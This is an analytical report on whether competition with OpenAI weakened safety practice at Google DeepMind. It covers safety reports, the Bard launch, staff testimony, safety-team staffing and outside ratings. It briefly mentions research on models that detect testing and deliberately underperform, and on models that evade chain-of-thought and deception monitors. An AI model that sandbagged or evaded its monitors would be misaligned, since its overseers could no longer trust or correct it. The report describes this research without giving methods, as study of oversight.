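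Google's reporting on its main models improved markedly in November 2025. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated the day of the launch. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is dated the same month, so it came at most 12 days later. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

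Google also announced at the launch that it had given UK AISI early access and obtained assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This largely addresses the strongest complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although "early" could mean two days or a month. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind (2025) described a partnership with UK AISI that included research on how AI may affect the economy.

By then Google had met part of the letter's first demand. Version 3.0 of the framework, published 24 days after the letter, ended the exemption for experimental releases. The letter probably wasn't the main cause, since Google must have been drafting the new version for some time.

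Google DeepMind also published the model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) on time. It presented 3.1 Pro as its most advanced model for complex tasks, but a version of its frontier safety page that already includes the April 2026 framework lists a full safety report for Gemini 3 Pro and not for 3.1 Pro. This is consistent with the rule of one full report per model family.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Its chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on independent outside testing. Google also examined whether Argon could recognize when it was being tested and deliberately underperform, and how well its safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them.

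Google concluded in its safety report that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that humans remained involved even where parts of the work were being automated. A month earlier, Google had credited long-running loops of AI agents with refining the models behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Kavukcuoglu made a similar claim about self-improvement in November. These statements can all be true if agents speed up some steps while human work on the others still limits the overall pace. But Google has a commercial reason to stress the acceleration to investors and a regulatory reason to play it down in a safety report.

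The one-report rule will matter more for Gemini 4 than it did before because Carbon surpassed Argon after only four weeks. If Google relies on the October report for the whole family, its fullest published tests will cover a model that customers have already stopped using. Google claims that Neon has the same protection against severe misuse as Carbon. It also claims a 99.2% pass rate on its internal test of honesty in AI agents, but outsiders can learn very little from that single figure.

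People with early access may also get a model before its card is published. Google announced Carbon on 28 October, but an edition of the index whose newest entry is dated 5 November doesn't include it. Argon's card is dated the day of the model's wider release, 13 days after vetted partners got access. Google may have given those partners safety information privately.

### Why the reports improved

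Google's competitive position doesn't explain why its safety reporting improved. Its reporting was poor in March 2025, when its models were near the top, and good in November 2025, when it took the lead. Before Argon, its best available model had fallen to tenth on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google then published its longest safety report yet.

This counts against the idea that Google reports less whenever it has to catch up. It also doesn't fit Armstrong's model, which predicts the least caution when the leading firms are nearly level, as they were around Gemini 3. But the model is about precautions, and a company could publish more while taking fewer precautions.

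The law explains the timing better. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3. Google signed the accompanying code of practice, which calls for a "Safety and Security Model Report", nearly the same title as the document on Argon. Since January 2026, California's SB-53 has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Google now has to produce much of this material regardless of what its rivals do.

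If the law is the main reason for the improvement, the improvement should last through another scare like the one ChatGPT caused, but it may go no further than the law requires.

### The model Google never released

Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its launch dates in the summer of 2026 and never came out. The people closest to the work blamed the model's quality, although from the outside it looks like the company held back an unready model despite heavy pressure to ship it.

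Three GDM engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Shao relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidate models because they weren't enough of an improvement on the much cheaper Flash models. None of these accounts mentions a failed safety test. A spokesperson told Nolan in August that the model was in testing, but the tests could have been of its coding.

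In September Google announced it no longer planned to release the model, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* said Google had moved on to Argon.

The delay is evidence that competition can slow a release, not that Google was being cautious. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been further behind, Google could probably have launched 3.5 Pro in June as a respectable successor to 3.1 Pro. Because they were ahead, a June launch would have made Google's flagship look second-rate. Most models of technology races leave out this effect, because in them a team can only gain by finishing sooner.

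The extra months allowed Google's safety staff to spend more time with the model. Anything they found will probably stay private, because Google publishes model cards only for models it releases. Staff may have used the discarded candidates for their own work in the meantime.

### Why Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon

Google cited safety as its reason for delaying a wider release of Argon. On 30 September, it released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The testers got access through Fairwind, a Google programme that vets organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share the model.

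The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers and businesses, and its *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) announced access for Pro and Ultra subscribers. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Free users still couldn't use the model, as Digital Trends noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

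A Pro subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, which a criminal could easily afford. So the 13 days made people safer only if Google used them to improve its safeguards or defenders used them to repair software. There is some sign that defenders did. Google reported that early testers had found a flaw, missed by other advanced models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Google also kept a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities for Fairwind members after 13 October, while designing Argon to refuse requests that could help with attacks.

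Google had other reasons to limit access at first. It was short of computing power and had always planned to serve paying customers first, which makes more sense as a way to ration hardware than as a defence against hackers. In June, the US government had also briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models it had already released, and had since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models. Google could reasonably prefer two weeks of restricted access to a forced withdrawal.

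Competition gave Google a reason to release its models sooner, and that reason was stronger for Carbon than for Argon. Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index for at most three weeks after its announcement. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November, again after 13 days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If Google held Carbon back for the same reason as Argon, it gave up more than half of the model's time in the lead.

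## What employees and former employees report

Outsiders depend on people who have worked at Google to learn who objected to a launch and what happened to the objection, since release dates and model cards don't record this. A few dozen of these people have talked to reporters, posted online or given interviews since ChatGPT came out. Most are critical, but they complain about quite different things, and some of the angriest complaints have little to do with ChatGPT.

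### Bard and its reviewers

Bloomberg published the most detailed account in April 2023, the month Alphabet formed Google DeepMind. Its reporters used internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. Insurance Journal republished the article as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Shortly before releasing Bard in March 2023, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had written in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong, so doubts about Bard extended well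 beyond the 18 people who spoke to Bloomberg.

In December 2022, after the code red, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai told the group that products would still need 100% in some categories, such as child safety. She said they might not need 99% for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

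That is the closest thing on record to a figure for the risk that Google said, in its slides a few weeks later, it would "recalibrate". If the old standard had been 99%, the permitted shortfall would have grown from one percentage point to between 15 and 20. But Gennai was speaking loosely, Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, and we don't know whether earlier products ever reached 99%.

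In March 2023, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

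The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but Gennai didn't deny in her statement that her reviewers had advised against a launch. Bard's launch is the clearest known case of Google releasing an AI product over its own reviewers' objections while trying to catch up with OpenAI. It is less clear that the decision was reckless, since some staff told Bloomberg that Google had checked its new products sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

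The workers also said that managers had told people responsible for the safety of new products not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Two employees said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google had also introduced guidelines for internal mailing lists, officially to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw them as a way of policing speech. A Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

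Competition explains the timing of Gennai's meeting and Bard's launch, but it explains less of the ethics staff's weakness, because reviewers had already lost much of their standing before ChatGPT put pressure on them. More than a dozen of Bloomberg's sources said a turning point came when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021.

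### Impatient engineers

In January 2023, the Washington Post interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, without saying how many came from each company. They described pressure to move faster, which could override safety concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the article under the title *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

Some of the pressure to release AI products faster came from staff, not just executives. Google's AI engineers had been sending memos about adding chat to Search for years, and some were frustrated with the safety process because they felt that Google never released its best technology for fear of bad publicity. Meta employees were also circulating memos that urged faster approvals. ChatGPT strengthened the position of people inside Google who already wanted to launch.

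A former Google AI researcher said many colleagues were uneasy about replacing a page of links with a single authoritative answer, because Google would then be responsible for it.

Gebru doubted that sidelining the responsible AI team would change much, because those who warned of harm had never had power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. She thought Google had been slow because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation, until ChatGPT threatened its core business. Google had fired Gebru, so she had reason to be harsh. But she attributes less of the safety staff's weakness to ChatGPT than most critics do, because she thinks they were already powerless before its release.

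Google spokesperson Lily Lin told the Post that the company continued to test its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

Both articles are about product safety at Google, mostly before GDM existed, so like the code red they are weak evidence about frontier safety.

### Research that GDM held back

The earliest substantial staff testimony about Google DeepMind appeared in the Financial Times on 1 April 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted some of the details: DeepMind embargoed "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to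 convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

"I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said. After ChatGPT, GDM would understandably not want to give away another such design, and *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that the new rules on publishing research were meant to keep a competitive advantage.

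Competition changed how GDM treats research, but that doesn't mean it made GDM's models less safe. Withholding a method for building stronger models may even improve safety if it keeps the method from a careless developer. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed a more troubling claim, that GDM had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If any of those weaknesses were safety faults, users and other labs would have learned about them late or not at all.

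Six months is long enough that an embargoed paper about a fault in one Gemini model could come out after the model's successor. But the accounts don't establish that GDM applied the embargo to safety papers, and it has continued to publish some. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at GDM, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that GDM had published more about its safety evaluations than most other companies. He mentioned papers on testing for dangerous capabilities and on a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

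Competition after ChatGPT gave Google a new reason to restrict publication, but the company already had disputes over inconvenient research. It had fired Gebru over a paper criticising large language models. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist who left in February 2023, told Bloomberg that Google had questioned his use of its name on a paper arguing that a foundation model can't be large, robust and privacy-preserving at once. He published it under his academic affiliation instead.

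### Catching up for the second time

Nolan's August 2026 article for Fortune drew on three current GDM engineers and one former employee. All four said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale. The engineer who reported working 60-hour weeks said people pushed themselves hard "because it is a race". The same engineer said that catching up also became "political" when Google finally noticed that it had neglected coding.

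The engineers also feared that Google DeepMind was losing its independence. One said many colleagues were upset about Hassabis stepping down as chief executive and about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for a while. Staff in London had felt for months that power was shifting to California.

Google disputed this. A spokesperson said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. On burnout, Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

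In Nolan's account, the employees themselves blame competition for their working conditions. But Nolan quoted none of them on safety testing, and their main technical complaint was that Google had been too slow to improve a capability. A tired tester on a 60-hour week may miss a dangerous result, but nobody has reported this happening.

The largest dispute between GDM's own staff and its management, however, was about who would use Gemini.

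### Turner, Kirsch and the union

Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on GDM's AI safety team. Turner explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the reason was Google's agreement with the Pentagon, which contained no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner's campaign began in January, after federal officers shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He soon turned to military AI. The Pentagon was pressing developers to accept "all lawful use" of their models and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures from GDM and Google's research staff on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He also recruited eight of the 18 GDM employees who signed a court brief supporting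 Anthropic.

Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon. A review body would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would have to disclose any case in which executives overruled that body. He sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They never gave him an assessment. Senior managers had assured him that Google would not accept such a deal, but on 27 April the press reported that it had.

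Andreas Kirsch, a GDM research scientist, publicly criticised the agreement while still working there. Nolan reported that he called its restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he felt "incredibly ashamed". More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Sofia Liguori, a GDM research engineer in Britain, said management responded by encouraging staff to trust the leadership. Managers also told staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", which normally means sending requests to a model that the developer runs.

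In May, London staff began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Nolan traced the drive to February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and described the Pentagon agreement as the final straw. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union should represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

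All these complaints concern military use. Turner wrote that "profit and pressure" had defeated Google's ethical commitments, and most of the pressure he described came from the government. When he warned colleagues that Google would give in, he pointed to its government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases, neither of which resulted from ChatGPT.

Axios reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the agreement. Turner knew of only one besides himself, René Mayrhofer, who was responsible for Android platform security and didn't work at GDM. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quoted Mayrhofer's farewell note, in which he objected to the military deals and to Google abandoning its carbon-neutral goals because of the energy its AI models use. Theשecond objection is more closely related to the AI race, but it is about the climate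 rather than safety.

Competition made it harder for Google to refuse the Pentagon. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so if Google had declined alone, the military would have bought from someone else. Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its AI whatever Google did. But he argues that if Google had shown its independence earlier, it could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic to resist the Pentagon.

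Turner also connects the agreement to frontier safety. He expects that any credible case for the safety of an advanced Gemini model will rely heavily on checking its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, for signs of deception. Google's staff can't do this on a classified network, and the military may not have people trained to do it. He suspects that the "API access" means a copy of Gemini on the Pentagon's own servers.

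The danger he describes is serious regardless of how quickly Google tested the model. In his long, angry essay, he never accuses GDM of shortening safety tests to keep up with OpenAI. A member of the safety team could well have noticed if it had. But his silence is only weak evidence that it didn't, since he was writing about something else and may have felt bound by confidentiality. He did say in Google's favour that an ethics review had apparently led the company to stop bidding for a drone contract.

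### Rohin Shah on working inside GDM

Shah's interview is the fullest public account by someone still in charge of safety work at GDM, and he is much less worried than most of the people above. Play Podcasts dates its release to 2 June 2026, but Wiblin, the host, recorded it on 4 December 2025, 16 days after Gemini 3 came out, when Google was in the lead. Shah was speaking before the Pentagon agreement and before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its deadlines. He stressed that he was giving his own opinions, not Google's.

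Listeners most often asked Shah whether his team could veto a model. It can't. "Our role is advisory," he said, and Pichai can overrule its recommendations. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now helps lead Gemini's post-training. If she agrees, she raises it one level up and recommends against the launch.

Shah dislikes the idea that a safety team needs a veto, because it treats the team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic", although he believes they do care. A single Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can make the model worse at something unrelated, so GDM can make only a few safety changes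 at a time. Competition probably makes this worse, since a slower or clumsier model loses customers, but Shah attributed the limit to the difficulty of the engineering.

He said companies keep launch schedules as short as possible, so requiring tests before release gives their designers a strong incentive to make them quick. "We probably could do better if we had more time," he said. His team can ask for more time and sometimes push back, but "it's not an infinite amount".

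Shah defends the company, but his account is the most direct evidence from GDM that haste affects frontier safety testing. He doesn't think the effect is very dangerous, because AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and GDM can set its warning threshold well below the dangerous level and rely on a test of an earlier model. He makes an exception for how a model tends to behave, which can change sharply between versions. GDM checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, incite violence or help write a suicide note, and he said it won't launch the model if the results are bad enough.

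Shah's argument about capabilities depends on how much a model can improve between tests. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, the alert threshold is 80, and a version tested a month ago scored 75, then a gain of five points a month puts the new model at about 80, which triggers the alert before the model is dangerous. With a gain of 30 points, the new model passes 100 before anyone has tested it. Shah expects progress to be smooth relative to computing power and labour, but says it could become much faster in calendar time if AI takes over AI research. GDM's original testing schedule would have accounted for this because it was tied to effective compute.

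### Why Shah distrusts firm promises

Shah opposes firm safety commitments, partly because the research keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, many people in the field wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so the models could help with alignment research. Now they would rather filter it out, since a model might learn from it how to act like a malicious AI or evade its overseers. A company that had promised to include the material would be stuck with a bad policy.

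He also thinks such promises don't bind anyone. He considered it an improvement when Anthropic softened the strong language in the first version of its safety policy. He trusts Google's word more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google is "very paranoid" about what it says it will do. That caution is a fair reason to trust Google's honesty, though promises are also easier to keep when they are vague.

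Wiblin objected that outsiders have no particular reason to trust Shah and his colleagues to do the right thing later. Shah suggested independent auditors with enough access and time to understand the details and publish a partly redacted report, although Google DeepMind would have to grant them that access. He would also rather have standards for the whole industry than ask one company to act alone.

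Shah's view of safety reports may also explain why some of Google's have been thin. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that the Gemini 3 Pro report gave no figures for a test that was important in ruling out a dangerous level of hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was reliable enough for the decision but still changing, so next year's figures wouldn't be comparable. He thinks the report is mainly meant to record that GDM has formally judged a model safe, and that the details belong in research papers. He refuses requests that he thinks would take up his team's time only to signal that it cares. If others at GDM agree with him, some details are missing because the safety staff don't think including them is worth the effort, and Google would leave them out even without a rival.

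A competitor's success may also have made some GDM researchers take safety more seriously, a possibility that accounts of the race's effect on safety usually leave out. GDM used to survey its researchers about the risks of AI and ask what had changed their minds. Shah recalled that, with perhaps one exception, they named an advance in capability, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. He didn't say when the surveys took place or how many people responded. A change of opinion also doesn't by itself give researchers more time to test models.

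Shah advised people who want safe AI to work at an AI company, saying that safety teams there are "probably the biggest force" on the technical side. He was recruiting at the time, but only people inside Google DeepMind can change how Gemini is trained, and his description of how hard that is makes his claim more believable.

### Leaving, leaking and staying

Employees who are content seldom contact reporters, so these accounts may overrepresent critics. Bloomberg's sources included ethics staff who had lost influence, and Nolan spoke to engineers during GDM's worst summer in years. Anonymity protects sources from retaliation, but it prevents readers from checking how close they were to the decisions they describe. Eighteen critics could be a small minority in a company of Google's size. The Bard story is better supported than the others because Bloomberg had documents and Gennai confirmed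 under her own name that the evaluation went to senior leaders.

Selection affects Shah's account too, because someone who thought an advisory role was useless would probably not stay to lead GDM's safety team. He was also talking in public about his employer and judging work for which he is partly responsible. Kirsch, a GDM scientist, attacked the company by name and kept his job, at least for a while, but he did so over a contract that had already divided the staff. His case therefore doesn't show that an employee could criticise a colleague's safety test as safely.

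The most reliable statements are those that don't serve the speaker's interests. Shah gained nothing by saying that his team has no veto and could test better with more time. Turner weakened his own case by mentioning the drone contract. Bloomberg's sources included people who thought Bard was safe enough.

People with opposite sympathies agree that reviewers advise and senior leaders decide. This happened in the Bard case, and almost three years later Shah described and defended the same arrangement at GDM. A safety team therefore depends on how much delay executives will accept, and they have less reason to accept delay when a rival is close. Shah's team runs GDM's tests for dangerous capabilities, so he probably knows how long it had to test each model, but he didn't give a figure.

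## Safety staffing, outside ratings and test incidents

GDM has published a little about how many people work on safety, and outside groups have graded the laboratory against its rivals.

### The size of the team

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team posted a summary of its work. The team, the laboratory's main group for technical research on existential risk, had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by then in 2024. When a reader asked how many people that was, a team member replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excluded some other safety staff at the laboratory, such as those who work on harms from present-day models.

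Together, the two growth rates come to about 90%, so the team nearly doubled while Google was rushing to catch up with OpenAI. Working backwards gives a team of roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out. The code red may have pulled people out of Trust and Safety, but it didn't shrink this team.

The team's share of GDM's staff may still have fallen. The post gave no figure for the whole laboratory, but the share would have fallen if GDM's staff grew by more than 90% over the same period. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 makes that quite possible, since it alone would have doubled the laboratory's staff if the two had been the same size. A drop caused by the merger would tell us little about priorities, because it could have happened without Google moving any researchers off safety.

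Information on staffing since August 2024 is less specific. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that frontier safety work had expanded substantially and now involved "a huge number of teams across Google", but they gave no headcount. The core team's numbers wouldn't include engineers in other departments who work part-time on Gemini's safeguards. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Shah, GDM was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the end of 2025.

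GDM is not unusually secretive about the size of its safety staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies roughly how many technical staff were on their safety teams and printed the replies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but did not give their sizes.

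In a February 2025 hiring post for Google DeepMind, Shah guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than GDM's, although Anthropic was a much smaller company than Google. He added that the two had produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and took this as a sign that his team was more productive per person. He may be right about productivity, but if he is also right about the team sizes, a rival under the same pressure and with less money chose to employ more safety researchers.

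### Computing power and money

GDM's posts give no figure for the computing power that safety research receives. Shah wrote in February 2025 that a shortage of chips wasn't holding up any of the team's projects, and that he didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. He estimated that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25%, would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Farquhar and Shah (2026) promised recruits "substantial amounts of compute" in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, again without a number.

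His answer is reassuring, but the team may have had enough chips because a few dozen people can only run so many large experiments. That could change as AI systems take over more of the research. Shah told Wiblin that such systems should be able to speed up safety work about as much as work on capabilities, "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". If he is right, how Google divides its chips between the two will matter more than the size of the safety team, and Google doesn't have enough chips even for its products.

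The budget of Google's technical AGI safety team is also unclear. Shah wrote that he was "pretty unsure" whether Google had spent less on the team than Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had spent on the whole field. He pointed out that DeepMind had had such a team since 2016, years before ChatGPT was released.

### What the team produced

The February 2025 post contains something more useful than a headcount. Shah listed six things he hoped the team would finish by the end of that year, and guessed that it would manage four or five. The July 2026 summary allows a rough check:

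| Goal for the end of 2025 | Work listed in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for AGI safety that goes beyond the Frontier Safety Framework | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in 2025 |
| Develop safeguards against misuse and sketch a safety case based on them | Safeguards in use in Gemini; no safety case listed |
| Build more tests for stealth and similar abilities, and monitors for deception | Tests for stealth and situational awareness; monitors on agents inside Google |
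| Study how far a model's written reasoning can be relied on for monitoring | Several papers |
| Show that debate between AI systems beats other methods on a realistic task | Experiments not yet published |
| Have safeguards based on a model's internal activity ready to deploy | Probes in use in Gemini |

By this count, the team did about as well as Shah had predicted, in a period when Google released Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and then fell behind again. But the team had an extra half year, and its own leaders wrote both the goals and the summary.

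The research on written reasoning was probably the part of this work with the most influence outside Google. Many researchers had given up on monitoring a model's chain of thought because the written steps often don't match what the model is doing. Shah's team argued that the mismatch occurs mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the steps. They said that on a task hard enough to be dangerous, the model has to write down its reasoning to succeed, so a monitor can read it. The team tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

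Such monitoring would stop working if developers switched to models that reason without writing out their steps. A competing laboratory would be tempted to switch if those models were faster or cheaper. GDM's safety team has developed a measure of how much hidden reasoning a model's design permits and applied it to DiffusionGemma, one of Google's experimental models. The team is also preparing for the possibility that models stop producing readable reasoning.

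The probes are a better test of whether safety research reaches customers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags likely misuse. Installing probes in Gemini meant changing many parts of the system that serves the model, and Shah and Farquhar say Google started early enough because of the Frontier Safety Framework. If they are right, a written policy got a complicated safeguard into a commercial product during the race, which is evidence against the view that GDM's promises are only for show.

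The team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that employees use. In July 2026, three months after Brin's memo on using such agents, Shah and Farquhar wrote that they were still improving the monitors' coverage, so some of the agents' work may have gone unmonitored.

Over these two years the team moved closer to product work. It used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now it works with the Gemini teams on how the models behave because, it says, today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over. That is a good reason, and safety techniques have to get into Gemini to protect anyone, though a sceptic could suspect that a company in a hurry had drawn its long-term researchers into product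 work. Shah conceded in 2025 that "constant pressures and distractions from more immediately pressing things" push AGI safety aside to some degree.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index. For the latest, it collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the categories they knew about. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

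The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. GDM must have done better than OpenAI in it, judging by the title of the press release for the second, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025). In that edition, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), GDM scored 1.76 out of a possible 4.3, a C-, against 2.10 for OpenAI and 2.64 for Anthropic. It has come third ever since. The table sets its grades in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) beside the latest ones:

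| Category | GDM, December 2025 | GDM, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | C | B- | B- | B+ |
| Overall | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |

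GDM's score fell by 0.07 between the last two editions, too little to be meaningful. One of its letter grades fell by one step and another rose by two, so based on the letters alone its score should have risen. Between those editions, the institute also added two indicators and a new expert, Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models discussed earlier.

The rise from 1.76 to 2.08 in the second half of 2025 is larger and coincides with Google's better reporting on Gemini 3. But the institute also had more information to grade that winter. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time. A company can therefore raise its score by describing existing practices in the survey.

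GDM's grade for safety frameworks fell from C+ to C even though it had tightened several rules in April 2026. The institute's experts were more concerned with what had been removed, writing that GDM had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that it was still unclear who could stop a launch independently of the executives. They also complained that, for all developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". For GDM, that exception now applies only to its rules about rivals' safeguards and security.

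Stuart Russell, one of the experts, blamed competition in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index. He said the capabilities race had become more extreme and that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. GDM's framework doesn't permit that, but it lets GDM decide how much risk is acceptable.

GDM lost some marks for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The experts cited staff dissent over military contracts under governance, and lawsuits over Character.ai, a separate company, under current harms. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models thoroughly.

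GDM's survey answers may be more informative than its grades. It disclosed that it had fine-tuned Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention this. It called the changes very minor. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they tested. Late changes like these would be expected on a tight schedule, though GDM didn't give a reason.

Google DeepMind also claimed to have fully implemented its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic said only that it had substantially implemented its own policy, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. This could mean Google DeepMind is more diligent, or that its framework is less demanding.

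SaferAI, another non-profit, publishes a narrower rating that ranks companies' written safety frameworks by how well they identify risks, set measurable thresholds for them, reduce them and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own grades on safety frameworks, so if both criticised the same clause in GDM's framework, that would be weaker evidence than two independent criticisms. Neither rating can show whether staff follow the frameworks once a launch date is close.

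### Why rivals are a weak comparison group

The effect of competition on safety at GDM can't be measured directly, because there is no version of GDM that didn't have to compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest substitute, since they sell similar products to the same customers, release models at a similar pace and are subject to many of the same laws. Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65 in the same edition. Grades should be similar across companies if competition alone determined how much each could do on safety, so companies in this race evidently have a good deal of choice.

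Comparing Google DeepMind's index score with Anthropic's can't show whether competition lowered both, because every company in the index is competing. If competition had lowered every score by half a point, the gaps between the companies would be the same.

DeepMind also has no outside rating from before ChatGPT to compare with later ones. The Future of Life Institute began grading two years after ChatGPT's release, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023.

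Google also differed from Anthropic in having a search business to defend. The companies influence each other as well, which makes Anthropic a poor comparison group for Google DeepMind. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The scores don't closely follow Google's position in the race, either. GDM's grade rose in December 2025, just after Gemini 3 had put it in front, but OpenAI's grade rose in the same edition, from C to C+, just after it had lost the lead. GDM's rise is therefore weak evidence that a lead makes a company more careful.

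### The test that reached real companies

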